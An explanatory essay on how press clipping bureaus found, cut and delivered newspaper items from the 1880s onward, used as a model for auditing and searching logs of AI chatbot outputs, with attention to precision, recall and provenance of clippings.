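# Press clipping bureaus as a model for logging and searching AI outputs

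## What were press clipping bureaus, and why compare them with logs of AI outputs?

A press clipping bureau was a business that searched newspapers for names and subjects its customers chose. Its staff read the papers as they came in, cut out the items that matched and mailed them to the customers, usually for a few cents apiece. The trade developed in Paris, London and New York around 1880. Its successors, called media monitoring services, cover broadcasts and websites as well as print.

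Companies that run AI chatbots now hold text that raises some of the same difficulties. There is far more of it than anyone can read, and many different people have a reason to want some small part of it. The bureaus spent decades working on this kind of problem with paper and human readers, and much of what they learned is more about finding the right text for each person than about handling paper.

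A *clipping* is an item cut out of a newspaper and kept or delivered separately. Bureaus pasted each one to a *slip*, a small label with the newspaper's name and the date. A customer's *standing order* was a list of names and subjects that staff matched against all new material.

A standing order brought a customer clippings from papers published after it was placed, but hardly any from earlier ones. In *Personal and Political Work*, part of an undated sales brochure in the Wilford Woodruff Papers, the bureau urged relatives, who often ordered obituary notices, to write at the earliest possible moment, because "we read only to order" and back matter was almost impossible to get. The staff cut out only what customers had already asked for, then moved on to the next day's papers.

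A customer also could not know in advance how many clippings an order would produce. The aviator Charles Lindbergh signed up with a small agency before his 1927 flight to Paris, and newspapers then covered the flight heavily. According to *The Press*, a May 1932 Time article on the clipping business, the agency later sued him for payment, and Lindbergh answered that he had contracted only for the first $35 worth.

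### Who paid for clippings

People who wanted to read about themselves supported the early trade. Time lists socialites, the newly rich, politicians, tycoons and stage performers among the customers who made the first large New York bureau prosper. Its owner, Henry Romeike, also sought out customers. On 3 August 1891 he wrote to the poet Walt Whitman that Whitman's work was attracting considerable attention, and offered to send him all notices of it from the papers of the United States and Canada.

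The Woodruff brochure describes more practical uses. A candidate for office could use clippings, mostly from papers that the candidate "has not time to read", to learn where an opponent was strong or weak. Campaign committees used clippings to follow local work, and the brochure also lists government departments, specialists and hobbyists (stamp collectors, chess players) as customers. Because the brochure is advertising, it is better evidence of what bureaus hoped to sell than of what customers got from them.

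Time reported in 1932 that only about a quarter of a bureau's revenue came from personal vanity, and the rest came from big business. Broadcasting companies bought the most clippings, followed by aviation, then theatre and cinema. The standard rate was 7½ cents a clipping for up to 100 a month, with discounts for bulk. The largest customer Romeike's firm had ever had in a single month was a public body, the commission that organised the bicentennial of George Washington's birth. It bought 39,771 clippings in February 1932, and 76,203 between New Year and the time of the article, which cost $3,048.12 at the minimum rate of 4 cents each.

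A few customers paid $5 a month for years to have a bureau watch for a name, and never received a clipping. They wanted assurance that their families were staying out of the press. Evidence that something has not happened is harder to supply than a bundle of reviews.

Scholars used clippings too. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, describing a project by the historian Anke te Heesen, lists collections that a Berlin physicist, a Hamburg economic archive and the artist Kurt Schwitters made from cut-up newspapers. Te Heesen's book *The newspaper clipping* (2014) covers 1870 to 1930 and likens that period's information overload to the internet's.

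### When the trade began

The oldest press clipping bureau on record, the Argus de la presse, opened in Paris in 1879, the year the Max Planck Institute also gives for the first clipping office. It sold actors the reviews of their own performances, so they didn't have to buy the whole paper. Newspapers had existed since the early seventeenth century, but they reached a mass public during the industrialisation of the nineteenth. The Institute credits much of this growth to the telegraph, the railways, and more international and specialised content. As newspapers grew, people in the public eye could no longer keep up with their coverage by buying the local papers.

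Accounts conflict on when Henry Romeike started his clipping bureau in London, but 1881 is plausible and 1852 is impossible. According to Time, he founded "the world's first clipping service" there in 1881 with a newsdealer named Curtice, who had unsold back issues every day. That date fits other traces of the firm, including a file of letters at Cambridge University Library catalogued as *Romeike and Curtice, Press Cutting Agency*, which the archivists tentatively date to 1884. Some encyclopedia pages give 1852, but Romeike was born in 1855, according to the Walt Whitman Archive, which draws on his obituary in The New York Times.

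Romeike's claim to be first is weaker. Paris was two years ahead of him, and he may not have been first even in London. Cambridge University Library's *Durrant's Press Cuttings Limited*, a catalogue record, dates a British rival to 1880. A single year in a catalogue is thin support for a ranking, and which London agency opened first remains unsettled. (The story of how Romeike got the idea, by watching an artist in Paris pay high prices for old newspapers that mentioned his exhibition, is one that Time itself calls a doubtful legend.)

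In New York, Romeike opened an office in lower Manhattan in 1884. Competitors followed within a few years, and more than a dozen bureaus were operating by the end of the century. By 1932, Romeike's bureau and one owned by the Massachusetts congressman Robert Luce together had about 80% of the American business.

### Prompts, outputs, transcripts and logs

A person using a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT types a request, called the *prompt*, and the AI model replies with a text, called the *output*. A conversation may include many prompts and outputs, and the model may also take actions with tools, such as searching the web or running code. The *transcript* is the whole exchange, including any such actions. The *log* is the stored record of transcripts, usually kept by the *provider*, the company that runs the model.

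The distinction between output and transcript matters because an output alone may not show whether the model was at fault. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph that insults a named politician. Read alone, the paragraph looks like a fault in the model. The transcript may show that the user asked for a satirical sketch, or pasted in the insult and asked for a translation. It may also show that the user asked an innocent question and had done nothing to prompt the insult.

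OpenAI's most recent daily total for ChatGPT is from August 2025, when Samaa TV reported that the company had announced users were sending more than three billion messages a day. That count covers all free and paid ChatGPT plans. It appears to exclude requests that other companies' software sends directly to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's total traffic was presumably larger.

The figure is over a year old and almost certainly too low by now. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion. If each person still sends as many messages as they did then, the total would be around five billion a day. This extrapolation is rough. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, though this should affect the growth rate less than the headcount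 if the counting method has stayed the same. The number of messages each person sends can also change. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

Even the older number is far more than people could read. Someone who spent one second on each message could read 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. Reading three billion messages a day would take about 104,000 such readers working every day of the week, and one second is not enough to understand most messages.

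### The problem the two have in common

In 1932 about 60 readers at Romeike's New York office searched 1,900 daily papers and 5,000 weeklies for some 7,000 names and words. No customer could have done that alone or wanted to, since each cared about a tiny share of what the papers printed. The bureau's business depended on being able to serve every standing order with one reading of a newspaper.

People who want AI outputs similarly look for particular kinds. A newspaper that suspects a chatbot of reproducing its articles wants the outputs that contain them. A regulator may want outputs that give medical advice to minors, and a researcher may want those that flatter the user. The provider's own safety staff also have lists of things to look for. Here, *auditors* are people outside the team that runs the model who check its outputs, whether they work for a court, a regulator or a university.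 An auditor's list is close to a standing order at a clipping bureau.

An auditor can search last year's AI transcripts for something nobody asked about at the time, if the provider kept them and allows the search, whereas a clipping bureau could do little for a customer who asked too late. At present, providers do most of the reading. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), for example, describes how people use ChatGPT, based on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. The published results are shares and rankings, such as how often a topic comes up at work or how countries compare in messages per person. They cover accounts that individuals manage and exclude enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so they probably underrepresent business and technical uses, as OpenAI acknowledges. These results may be enough to show general habits, but an auditor who needs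 all outputs of a certain kind cannot get them from percentages.

Whether a person or a program does the reading, a search can return irrelevant items or miss relevant ones. *Precision* is the share of returned items that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant items that the search returns.

One customer in Time's article wanted everything on batteries and had to weed out stories about arrests for assault and battery. The article gives no counts, so suppose that in one month the newspapers print 50 items about electric batteries. The bureau sends the customer 40 clippings, of which 30 are about electric batteries and 10 are about assaults. Then

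- precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%;
- recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

The customer can work out the precision by sorting the clippings into relevant and irrelevant ones. The customer can't work out the recall, because the 20 missed items are in newspapers the customer has never seen. To find them, somebody would have to go through the papers again, or at least a fair sample of them.

Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. If the bureau tells its readers to mark anything that contains the word "battery", they will miss fewer items but send more crime reports. Limiting them to articles with "electric battery" in the headline removes the crime reports, along with many items the customer would have wanted. Which error matters more depends on the use. A company that collects favourable reviews can tolerate low recall. The families who paid $5 a month for the reassurance of hearing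 nothing needed high recall, because an empty envelope was reassuring only to the extent that the readers would have caught an item if there had been one. An auditor who reports finding no dangerous outputs in a log needs high recall for the same reason.

Customers also needed to show later where an item came from. A politician who quoted a hostile editorial in a speech had to name the paper and the day, and the clipping's slip gave both. Other people had copies of that day's issue, so anyone who doubted the quotation could look for one. A lawyer or researcher who quotes an AI output also has to show where it came from, but must establish more: which model produced the text, when, and in reply to what prompt. An output usually has only one reader and one record, which the provider keeps.

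## How did a bureau find, cut and deliver items from thousands of newspapers?

In May 1932, Time described the routine at the Romeike bureau in Manhattan. Some of the staff marked newspapers, others cut them up, and others sorted the pieces for the mail. The trade was then about half a century old. The main scholarly account of it, Richard Popp's 2014 article in the Journal of American History, covers only 1880 to 1925.

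### One item's path through the office

Suppose a weekly paper in Florida has printed a report on the orange crop. (Oranges, cigarettes, electric lights and General Electric each had an extra large pigeonhole at the bureau.) The paper reaches the bureau in a mail bag, and staff sort it from the other mail. A reader, one of about 60 young women sitting at benches, looks through the whole issue. She marks the orange report and anything else a customer has ordered in pencil, then hands the paper on uncut.

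Boys cut out the items with razor-sharp knives instead of scissors and paste each one to a dated slip. A second group of young women sorts the slips into the pigeonholes, and the bureau mails out the slips that have collected there.

This arrangement kept the readers on the part of the job that took longest to learn. They earned about $20 a week, and Time called them a liability until they had about two years' experience.

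Newspapers are printed on both sides of the sheet, so cutting out one story can ruin another on the back. Libraries that did their own clipping often had this problem. In a survey of 34 libraries published in the Special Libraries Association's *Special Libraries, September-October 1913* (1913), Columbia University's journalism school reported having to buy second copies of some papers, including about twenty a year of The Times of London. Romeike's cutters must have faced the same problem on a larger scale.

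### How much each reader had to read

Time gives the number of readers and newspapers but not the workload, which takes a few assumptions to estimate:

- each of the 1,900 dailies came out six times a week and each of the 5,000 weeklies once, which makes 16,400 issues a week;
- one reader went through each issue, once;
- the 60 readers worked six eight-hour days a week.

Each reader then had about 273 issues a week, or 46 a day, and roughly ten and a half minutes per issue. If we guess that a typical daily had 16 pages and a typical weekly had 8, she looked at about 620 pages a day and had 47 seconds per page, including advertisements. Sunday editions would have added pages and a shorter working week would have left less time, so the true pace may well have been faster.

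To check a page against a list of 7,000 names and words in 47 seconds, a reader would have had to check about 150 of them a second, which no one could do. The readers had to know the names well enough to notice them while skimming, much as people notice their own name in print.

### How readers learned the names

Each reader had a typewritten list on the wall in front of her, with only the customers and subjects that were hardest to remember. She memorized most of the others. Twice a day, a forewoman rang a bell to call the staff to a bulletin board for what the bureau called "classwork". She carefully pronounced the names of new customers and repeated each one at both sessions every day for a week, or twelve times if the week had six working days.

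The bulletin board also displayed proofs of items that customers' publicity agents had just sent to the press, so the readers could recognise these items when newspapers printed them, even under different headlines.

Every reader watched for every customer, and so had 7,000 names to remember. Dividing the names among teams would have been worse, because every newspaper would then have had to pass through every team. With ten teams, each reader would have had only 700 names to remember, but the 60 readers would have had to do 164,000 readings a week instead of 16,400, with about one minute for each.

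The bureau read each paper once for all its customers, so a new customer added almost nothing to the reading time. However, 60 people had to remember one more name.

### Charging by the clipping

The 7½-cent rate covered 100 clippings a month. Customers who ordered more paid 5 cents each for the first 2,000. Price-cutting during the Depression had lowered the charge for larger lots to 4 cents, and some agencies reportedly offered clippings for as little as 1½ cents. Big accounts paid $500 to $600 a month, enough for roughly 10,000 to 15,000 clippings at 4 or 5 cents each.

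At $20 a week each, the readers cost about $5,200 a month. The bureau would have had to sell 130,000 clippings a month at 4 cents each just to cover their wages. It also had to pay the cutters and sorters and buy newspaper subscriptions, its largest expense after labour. One very large order, the George Washington Bicentennial Commission's 39,771 clippings in February, would have brought in about $1,590 at the minimum rate, nearly a third of the readers' wages that month.

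That order probably strained the cutters and sorters more than the readers. Spread over 25 working days, it came to nearly 1,600 clippings a day, or more than three a minute, and the staff had to cut, paste and sort every one. The readers' work must have been easy by comparison, because the papers mentioned George Washington so often that year.

Charging by the clipping also gave a bureau a reason to send too much, because it earned a few cents for each irrelevant clipping unless the customer objected. It lost a few cents when its readers missed an item, but the customer probably never found out. Romeike's once paid its readers by the piece, and Time reported that matters improved after it changed to a straight wage. If the "piece" was a marked item, as seems likely, readers had been earning more by marking doubtful ones.

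### One bureau's rules for its customers

The sales brochure in the Wilford Woodruff Papers gives one bureau's terms for taking orders. The bureau's identity is uncertain. The brochure probably dates from the 1890s, because one testimonial thanks the bureau for eleven months of editorial opinion on "the silver question", the dispute over silver coinage that divided American politics in that decade. Woodruff, who was president of the Mormon church, died in 1898. Two testimonials came from Boston, which would fit the bureau owned by Robert Luce of Massachusetts, but this is weak evidence because bureaus sold by mail.

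The bureau refused to let its employees judge whether an item was trivial. "We sell memory, not discrimination," it told customers. Its readers marked every item in which they found a customer's name, even if it was one line in a list of hotel guests. The bureau chose recall over precision because, it argued, one good clipping could pay for many worthless ones. Clippings cost 5 cents each, so a customer who found one in twenty useful paid a dollar for each useful one. That was cheap for a company following a competitor, but probably less attractive to an actor collecting reviews.

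The rule that readers mark every mention also had a practical reason. A reader with 46 newspapers to finish had no time to consider what each customer would find interesting, and 60 readers would have judged this differently. With every mention marked, customers at least knew what they were getting.

The bureau advised customers to avoid narrow orders. It warned that the more a customer restricted an order, the harder its limits were to remember and "the greater the danger useful matter will be omitted". Besides excluding useful items outside its limits, a narrow order could cause readers to miss items well within them. A reader who had to remember "school buildings, but only in New England, and only if the contract is above a certain sum" was more likely to forget the order altogether.

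"Better pay a little more," the brochure continues, "and make sure to get all you want." The bureau charged by the clipping, so it stood to gain from this advice, but the advice was probably sound given how the readers worked. Even a broad order, though, could not guarantee that a customer would get everything.

The bureau left more of the work of catching duplicates to its customers. It did not intend to send the same fact or comment twice unless asked, but considered some repetition unavoidable. The bureau's readers worked through different papers and could hardly know that a colleague had already marked the same story, and a reader who skipped everything that looked familiar would have missed some new items too. The bureau therefore accepted lower precision and gave credit for duplicates that customers returned at once or at the end of the month.

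Whether a duplicate was an error depended on the customer. Someone following a lawsuit needed only one report of each hearing, but a publicity office like the Bicentennial Commission's may have wanted every printing of the same announcement, because the number of papers that carried it was a measure of success.

The bureau also asked customers to tell it at once if it sent kinds of material they did not want. This feedback could improve precision but did little for recall.

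### Why readers forgot rare subjects

In 1913 the head of a clipping bureau told librarians which orders its readers forgot. The speaker was probably Luce, judging by remarks about public service and a part in regulating Boston's gas charges. According to the talk as printed by the Special Libraries Association, the readers best remembered topics that came up often and forgot orders for which there was very little to find. A scholarly friend had once offered, half in jest, a dollar for every clipping on vampires, but the bureau never earned a dollar from the offer. An order for poems about the apple had stayed on the readers' bulletins for years and wasted space. Customers who ordered everything on the tariff or the Panama Canal could expect the readers to miss nothing.

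The bureau tried daily lectures, printed bulletins in front of each reader and reminders of every kind. None fully solved the problem, and the speaker did not expect anything to while the work relied on human memory.

Readers tended to forget orders for names that never appeared, which was a problem for the families who paid $5 a month to have such a name watched for. If the name did appear after five years, the reader who had that newspaper might no longer have been watching for it. Putting the name on the wall list would have helped, but the list had room for only a small part of the 7,000.

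The best remedy the speaker had found was to broaden the readers' task. At one point the bureau had orders for news of school buildings but not churches, garages but not stables, and hospitals but not jails, and the readers could not keep the orders straight. The bureau told them to mark all construction news, and the mailing clerks then threw away the clippings that no customer had ordered. Likewise, it had readers mark every book review they saw.

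The method avoided much of the conflict between precision and recall by splitting the decision in two. A reader going through a page in under a minute only had to recognise construction news, so she missed less of it. A clerk at the mailing desk then had time to compare each clipping with the current orders, and the customer received only what matched. In effect the bureau did sell some discrimination, but the clerks supplied it instead of the readers. Staff had to cut and paste items that were then thrown away, but the speaker considered this extra labour small beside the gain in thoroughness.

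The speaker wanted the bureau to go further and cut out every headed article in the periodicals and all the serious general matter in the newspapers, if some organisation would make it practicable. The bureau would only then check the clippings against its orders, and librarians would have little reason to complain about readers' memories.

### The errors that customers noticed

Time's examples of mistakes all involve words with more than one meaning. Besides the mix-up over batteries, a customer named Levy received dozens of clippings about a tax levy. The Country Gentleman, a magazine, got references to country gentlemen. An olive growers' association received reports on the death of the film actress Olive Thomas.

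In each case the reader picked out the right word used in the wrong sense. These are failures of precision, and they made good stories because customers saw the mistakes. If a reader skipped an article that named Levy, the customer got no clipping and had no story to tell. The anecdotes therefore don't show which type of error was more common.

Librarians were better placed than most customers to notice omissions, because many of them read and clipped newspapers themselves. In the 1913 survey, they judged the bureaus almost unanimously unfavorably. They found the service often satisfactory on simple general subjects, but inadequate for specific information and of no practical use for scientific purposes. They also complained of mutilated articles, slow delivery and clippings credited to the wrong newspaper.

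Their main complaint was that the bureaus did not read enough publications, particularly scientific, technical and trade papers. A customer can't tell whether an item is missing because the bureau didn't take the paper or because a reader's memory lapsed. Suppose a bureau's papers carry 70% of the relevant items in print, and its readers catch 80% of those. The customer then receives 56% of the relevant items (0.7 × 0.8), and better training for the readers could raise that figure to 70% at most.

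Some libraries still paid for clippings on particular names or local subjects. The National City Bank of New York, for example, used Romeike's for items about the bank and its president. Such orders suited the bureaus' methods because the name was easy to recognise and general newspapers were the right place to look.

### Why nobody knew how much the bureaus missed

No measured recall rate for a clipping bureau is known. In three cases, a library came close to measuring one by sending the same instructions to three bureaus at the same time. The survey committee concluded from the results that the bureaus differed little in efficiency and read too few specialist papers, but it published no counts.

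Counts from two bureaus would have been enough to estimate a bureau's recall, the share of all relevant items that it found. Suppose bureau A finds 40 relevant items, bureau B finds 30, and 24 of them are the same. Bureau A has found 24 of B's 30 items, or 80%. If B's items are a fair sample of everything relevant, A's recall is also about 80%, and there are about 50 relevant items in all (40 ÷ 0.8).

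But B's items are unlikely to be a fair sample, because both bureaus read mostly the same general newspapers and their readers tend to forget the same rare subjects. The estimate is therefore more useful as an upper limit on A's recall than as a measurement of it. If another 30 relevant items appeared in trade papers that neither bureau took, the true total would be 80 and A's recall would be only 50%.

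In the brochure in the Woodruff papers, the bureau offered a week's trial against any competitor and promised to charge nothing unless the customer acknowledged that its work was better. Such a trial could show which of two bureaus found more, but not how much both had missed.

The same uncertainty lasted into the age of computers. *Texas Clipping Effort Doesn’t Leave Placement Tracking to Sheer Luck* (Phillips, 2004) describes how the agricultural news office at Texas A&M University stopped using a commercial service it had used since before 1990. The office paid about $2,000 a year and supplied a list of keywords and newspapers. By the late 1990s, its writers kept finding articles in Texas dailies that contained the keywords but never arrived in the monthly packet. The packet also included items they had not asked for, such as wedding announcements of former members of 4-H, a youth organisation.

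The service gave credit for wrong clippings if the office returned them within 30 days. The office staff rarely did, because sorting and mailing them took too long. Such a policy does little to improve precision if claiming the credit takes more effort than it is worth.

In September 2002 the office began clipping for itself. It subscribed to 30 of the state's roughly 90 daily papers and gave a student the job for 20 hours a week. With 210 newspapers a week, that left less than six minutes for each, and the student also had to cut, copy and file the articles and enter them in a database. Papers piled up whenever the student was away, and the staff did not finish the August 2003 issues until 24 September.

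For the second year, the office hired two students and narrowed the search from all agricultural news to articles that mentioned the university's own programme. This saved time on filing and data entry but, as Phillips points out, not on reading, because someone still had to go through every paper just as carefully. Romeike's business had relied on the same fact, that most of the cost of looking through a newspaper is the same whether the reader wants one item or twenty.

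The first year produced about 3,000 clippings, roughly a third of them connected with the university's programme. It also gave the office a reason to trust low counts, which a clipping service's customer did not have. The Port Arthur News ran only ten articles on agriculture in twelve months, while the San Angelo Standard-Times ran 257. If an outside service had sent ten clippings from Port Arthur, the office could not have told whether the paper had published little about farming or the service's reader had missed most of the articles.

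Phillips considered the in-house method more expensive than perhaps any commercial service. To measure the old service's recall rate, the office would have had to receive that service's packets for the same months and papers and count how many of the office's own clippings were in them. Phillips reports no such comparison.

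## What made a clipping checkable, and what did cutting it out lose?

Anyone could check a clipping against another copy of the issue named on its slip, but a customer had no good way to find out what the bureau had missed.

Suppose that in 1905 an editor denies having printed an item that a politician has read aloud from a clipping. A listener who wants to know which of them is right can

1. note the newspaper and date on the slip;
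2. go to a place that keeps back issues, such as a public library or the newspaper's own office;
3. look for the item in that day's issue and compare the wording.

If the clipping matches the issue, it is genuine, and the listener doesn't have to trust the politician or the bureau. A forger could have a false clipping printed, but couldn't add it to the copies already in libraries and subscribers' homes. The same check exposes an honest mistake on the slip, because the item won't be in the issue the slip names.

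A fragment can sometimes be traced to its source without a slip. The Acton Historical Society's *Shreds of History* describes a damaged piece of newspaper about the Massachusetts convention of 1788 on ratifying the US Constitution. The society searched digitized newspapers and found an exact match in the Independent Chronicle and the Universal Advertiser of 17 January 1788. The full issue also supplied a missing passage reporting that the town of Acton had sent Asa Parlin to the convention.

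Lawyers in an Alabama insurance dispute relied on a newspaper publisher's archive. In July 1957 the clock tower of the Dallas County courthouse in Selma collapsed, and the debris contained charred timber. The county blamed lightning and claimed on its insurance. The insurers argued that the char came from a much older fire. They produced the Morning Times of Selma for 9 June 1901, which reported that the courthouse's unfinished dome had burned that night. The editor of the paper's successor testified that the publisher's archive held the issue.

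The editor could confirm that the newspaper was authentic, but not that the fire had happened. The report was hearsay, a statement by someone who is not in court to answer questions, which courts usually exclude. In *Dallas County v. Commercial Union Assurance Company* (1961), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted it anyway. The judges doubted that any eyewitness would remember the fire accurately after 58 years. They also reasoned that a small-town reporter who invented a fire at the new courthouse would have embarrassed himself and his paper. Publication therefore made the report easier to check, because it left copies to compare and put the story in front of people who could see the dome for themselves.

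Not everyone had access to the copies. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Copy and Paste Reigned in the Age of Scrapbooking*, Black Americans pasted lynching reports into scrapbooks because libraries were segregated and they couldn't count on being able to look the reports up later.

### What courts accept without a witness

Since 1975, when Congress enacted Rule 902(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party in a US federal court has usually not needed an editor to vouch for a newspaper. The rule requires no outside proof that "printed material purporting to be a newspaper or periodical" is genuine. The U.S. Code's *Rule 902. Evidence That Is Self-Authenticating* (2014) reprints the drafting committee's reason, which was that the likelihood of anyone forging a newspaper is "slight indeed". The other side may still dispute that a particular paper is genuine. The rule was still in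 force in November 2026, according to Crushendo's *FRE 902 Self-Authenticating Evidence*.

The rule establishes that a newspaper printed an article, not that the article is true. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press makes this distinction in *Newspaper articles*, a guide to the practice of different courts. The drafting committee also left open who is responsible for an item. For example, a genuine newspaper may carry an advertisement in a merchant's name that the merchant did not place.

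An authentic article can still be inaccurate, a distinction that mattered in a family dispute over the rights to the gospel song "I'll Fly Away." The rights depended partly on whether Albert Brumley had written the song as an employee of a music company. Two articles, from 1977 and 1986, described him as a salaried employee when he wrote it, but in a recorded conversation from 1977 he said he had sold the song for three dollars. The heirs who wanted to keep the articles out of the trial conceded that they were authentic. In *Brumley v. Albert E. Brumley & Sons* (2013), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the jury should have seen both articles and decided how much weight to give them.

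The Reporters Committee reports that state courts in Georgia and Connecticut do not treat newspapers as self-authenticating, while California presumes that a paper is genuine if it appears at least every three months. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 79D*, a library's photographic copy of a newspaper counts equally with the original if the person in charge certifies it. This certification serves much the same purpose as the check made by the doubtful listener of 1905, but without the trip.

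None of these rules mentions clippings. A loose column of print without the newspaper's title or date hardly purports to be a newspaper, so a lawyer would do better to use the slip to find the whole page. Rule 902(7), which accepts labels a business has attached to show origin, might cover the slip itself. But the committee justified that rule by the penalties for trademark infringement and the public's reliance on brand names, and neither applies to a slip that an office boy pasted on.

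In *Trust, But Verify* (2025), the legal scholar Sydney Beckman argues for abolishing the newspaper rule and the rule on labels, because both let in evidence that no person has confirmed, forgery has become easy, and requiring a witness or similar proof would add little burden. The argument is strong for a printout or a picture of an article, but weaker for an old issue that several libraries hold on paper, because better forging tools do not help anyone change those copies.

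### When the comparison fails

A newspaper's name and date do not always identify one text. Large papers printed several editions a day and changed the contents between them, so a library may have kept an edition that lacks the clipped item. Library records can distinguish editions. The one for The Daily News-Telegram (1953), a Texas paper, gives a volume, an issue number and "Ed. 1" as well as the date. If a clipping gives only the paper's name and date, finding the item confirms the clipping, but failing to find it does not show that the clipping is false.

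Few libraries keep printed newspapers for long. Danvers Library in Massachusetts keeps printed copies of The Boston Globe for one month, according to its *Guide to Newspapers at the Library*. For older issues, readers use a commercial database that goes back to 1872. Most people who check an old clipping today are therefore comparing it with a scan.

Some issues no longer exist in any form. So much of the early Black press was lost that researchers needed a 401-page guide, *Extant collections of early Black newspapers* (1981), to find what remains from 1880 to 1915. If the last copy of an issue is gone, a clipping may be the only evidence of what the paper printed, and its slip records only what the person who pasted it claimed. A dated advertisement on the back might support the date, but nobody can check the wording against another copy.

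Under Massachusetts law, a court may accept a photograph of a lost document in place of the original if a business routinely made such copies, made this one to keep a permanent record, and lost the original only afterwards. The routine makes up for the missing original because a routine copy is unlikely to have been faked for a particular lawsuit.

### What cutting took away

Even a genuine clipping with a correct slip leaves out much of what a reader of the whole newspaper would have seen, such as where the item appeared. Each January the Chicago Tribune published a count of the previous year's lynchings. The Chicago Reporter's *A man was lynched yesterday* reports that the count from 1886 was on page 13, in a long inventory of deaths that also covered fires, floods, suicides and railroad accidents. The passage opens with "Judge Lynch did a thriving business" and gives 181 victims, down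 from 195 the year before.

Someone who received only that passage would have the figures and the jocular tone, but could not tell whether the Tribune had printed it on the front page. The page number and the surrounding list are better evidence of how much the editors thought the killings mattered. A clerk could have written the page number on the slip in a second or two, but preserving the neighbouring items would have meant keeping the whole page.

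Cutting also separated a report from any later correction. On 25 January 1883 the Alexandria Gazette partly confirmed a story that a mob in Russell County, Virginia, had lynched Evan Griffith and O. F. Ferrall, two white men accused of cattle theft. Within days two other papers reported that the mob had dragged the men into the woods and threatened to hang them, but spared them once they handed over the $18,000 they had stolen. A modern inventory of lynchings still listed both as dead until De Fazio (2019), in *Improving Lynching Inventories with Local Newspapers*, checked it against the Virginia press.

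A clipping bureau with a standing order for reports of lynchings might also have cut out the correction, if it subscribed to one of the papers that printed it. The correction would then have arrived as a separate clipping on another day, possibly weeks later. The owner could not have known from the first clipping to look for a correction.

### Why a file of matches cannot give a rate

The bureau's cutters also threw away the newspapers in which its readers had found nothing. Those papers were useless to a customer who wanted to read reports, but they mattered to anyone who wanted to count the reports.

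Suppose a safety campaigner orders everything about boiler explosions and receives 20 clippings in March and 30 in April. It looks as if the newspapers are paying more attention to the subject. Whether they are depends on how many issues the bureau read:

| | March | April, same papers | April, twice as many papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clippings received | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Issues read | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
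| Clippings per 1,000 issues | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

Suppose a campaigner's clippings rose from 20 to 30. If the bureau read the same papers both times, coverage rose by half. If it read twice as many the second time, coverage per paper fell by a quarter. The campaigner's file is identical in both cases, because it holds only the 30 clippings, with no record of the other issues the bureau read.

A register of every issue read, including those without a match, would have supplied the missing number. Bureaus charged by the clipping and had little reason to give customers such a list. It would have been especially useful to families who paid a bureau hoping it would find nothing, because it would have shown them which papers had been checked.

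The register would still have given only a rate of coverage, because one spectacular explosion can produce 30 reports while small ones can go unreported. To find out whether boilers had become more dangerous, the campaigner would need to count separate explosions and divide by the number of boilers in use.

### Archives built from clippings

Libraries and research institutes still built large archives from clippings, some with the bureaus' help. Hampton, a Black college in Virginia, gathered its file through the American Press Information Bureau, the Philadelphia Bureau of Press Clippings and other services, according to ProQuest. Its librarians sorted the clippings by subject and then by date. Items that the bureaus' readers missed were presumably missing from Hampton's file too, unless its librarians found them on their own.

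In Hamburg, an archive that began in 1908 as part of a colonial institute developed a more elaborate index. Its head, Heinrich Waltz, devised the "Hamburg System" in 1911, as Leveknecht, in *The origin of the press archives at the Hamburg Institute*, recounts. Staff gave each article a code for its country, theme or product, which was also the shelf mark of the folder where they filed it by date. One surviving folder has two numbers in its code, one for the city of Hamburg and one for newspaper and journal studies, as the catalogue entry in ZBW's *Hamburg : Newspaper and journal studies* shows. (ZBW is the German National Library of Economics, which now holds the archive.)

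A merchant interested in a product could therefore ask for its folder without guessing what words journalists had used. In 1928 the archive drew on more than 50 newspapers and 100 specialist journals and added about 1,200 clippings a day. It kept the system, with slight changes, until 1998. But staff had to choose a heading when they filed an article, so a historian with a question that cuts across the headings, such as how newspapers wrote about women in business, would have to search many folders.

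The Hamburg archive first covered German colonies and other overseas countries, then expanded to the whole world because local businesses, teachers and students wanted more. ZBW's *20th Century Press Archives* describes the combined holdings from Hamburg and Kiel, more than 30 million documents, as a basis for studying economic history "from a German perspective". ZBW also publishes a list of the newspapers and journals that staff evaluated. A researcher who finds no clippings from a paper can use the list to tell whether the archive never took it or staff found nothing worth keeping, but not how many issues they read.

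In 1924, Catherine Latimer, the New York Public Library's first Black librarian, started the clipping files at the Schomburg Center, the library's research centre for Black history in Harlem. Reference works had so little about Black people that librarians needed clippings to answer readers' questions, according to Price (2021), in *Library History*. The collection began as a simple card file and grew to hundreds of thousands of items. Staff also filled 296 scrapbooks, which researchers can look up in an alphabetical list of subjects, according to the New York Public Library. If the librarians clipped mainly what readers asked about, a file may be thin more because few readers in Harlem asked about its subject than because there was little news about it.

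### Counting lynchings from clippings

The records researchers have used most for counting are those of the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama. The sociologist Monroe Work built its records department from 1908 onwards. According to Monroe Work Today, his wife Florence, a former teacher, read material in advance and marked what he needed to see. Readers at a clipping bureau did the same job.

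The Tuskegee Institute's clipping file holds hundreds of thousands of items from more than 300 publications, dated 1899 to 1966. The National Historical Publications & Records Commission's *Tuskegee Institute News Clippings File* lists a microfilm edition of 252 reels with a printed guide. Some of the lynching reports are on boards. One board, Work (1905) in *Alabama Lynching Records*, has four articles about lynchings in different parts of the state in 1901. The institute used its records to compile a national total of lynching victims for 1882 to 1968, which Tuskegee University Archives (2021) give as 4,743 people, 3,446 of them Black and 1,297 white.

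The number of clippings from each year would be a poor guide to the number of killings. The New York Public Library notes that the file has few clippings from before 1910, which was shortly after Work arrived. A chart of clippings per year would rise at that point even if nothing had changed outside Tuskegee. Work avoided this problem by counting victims, but he had to decide which deaths to include.

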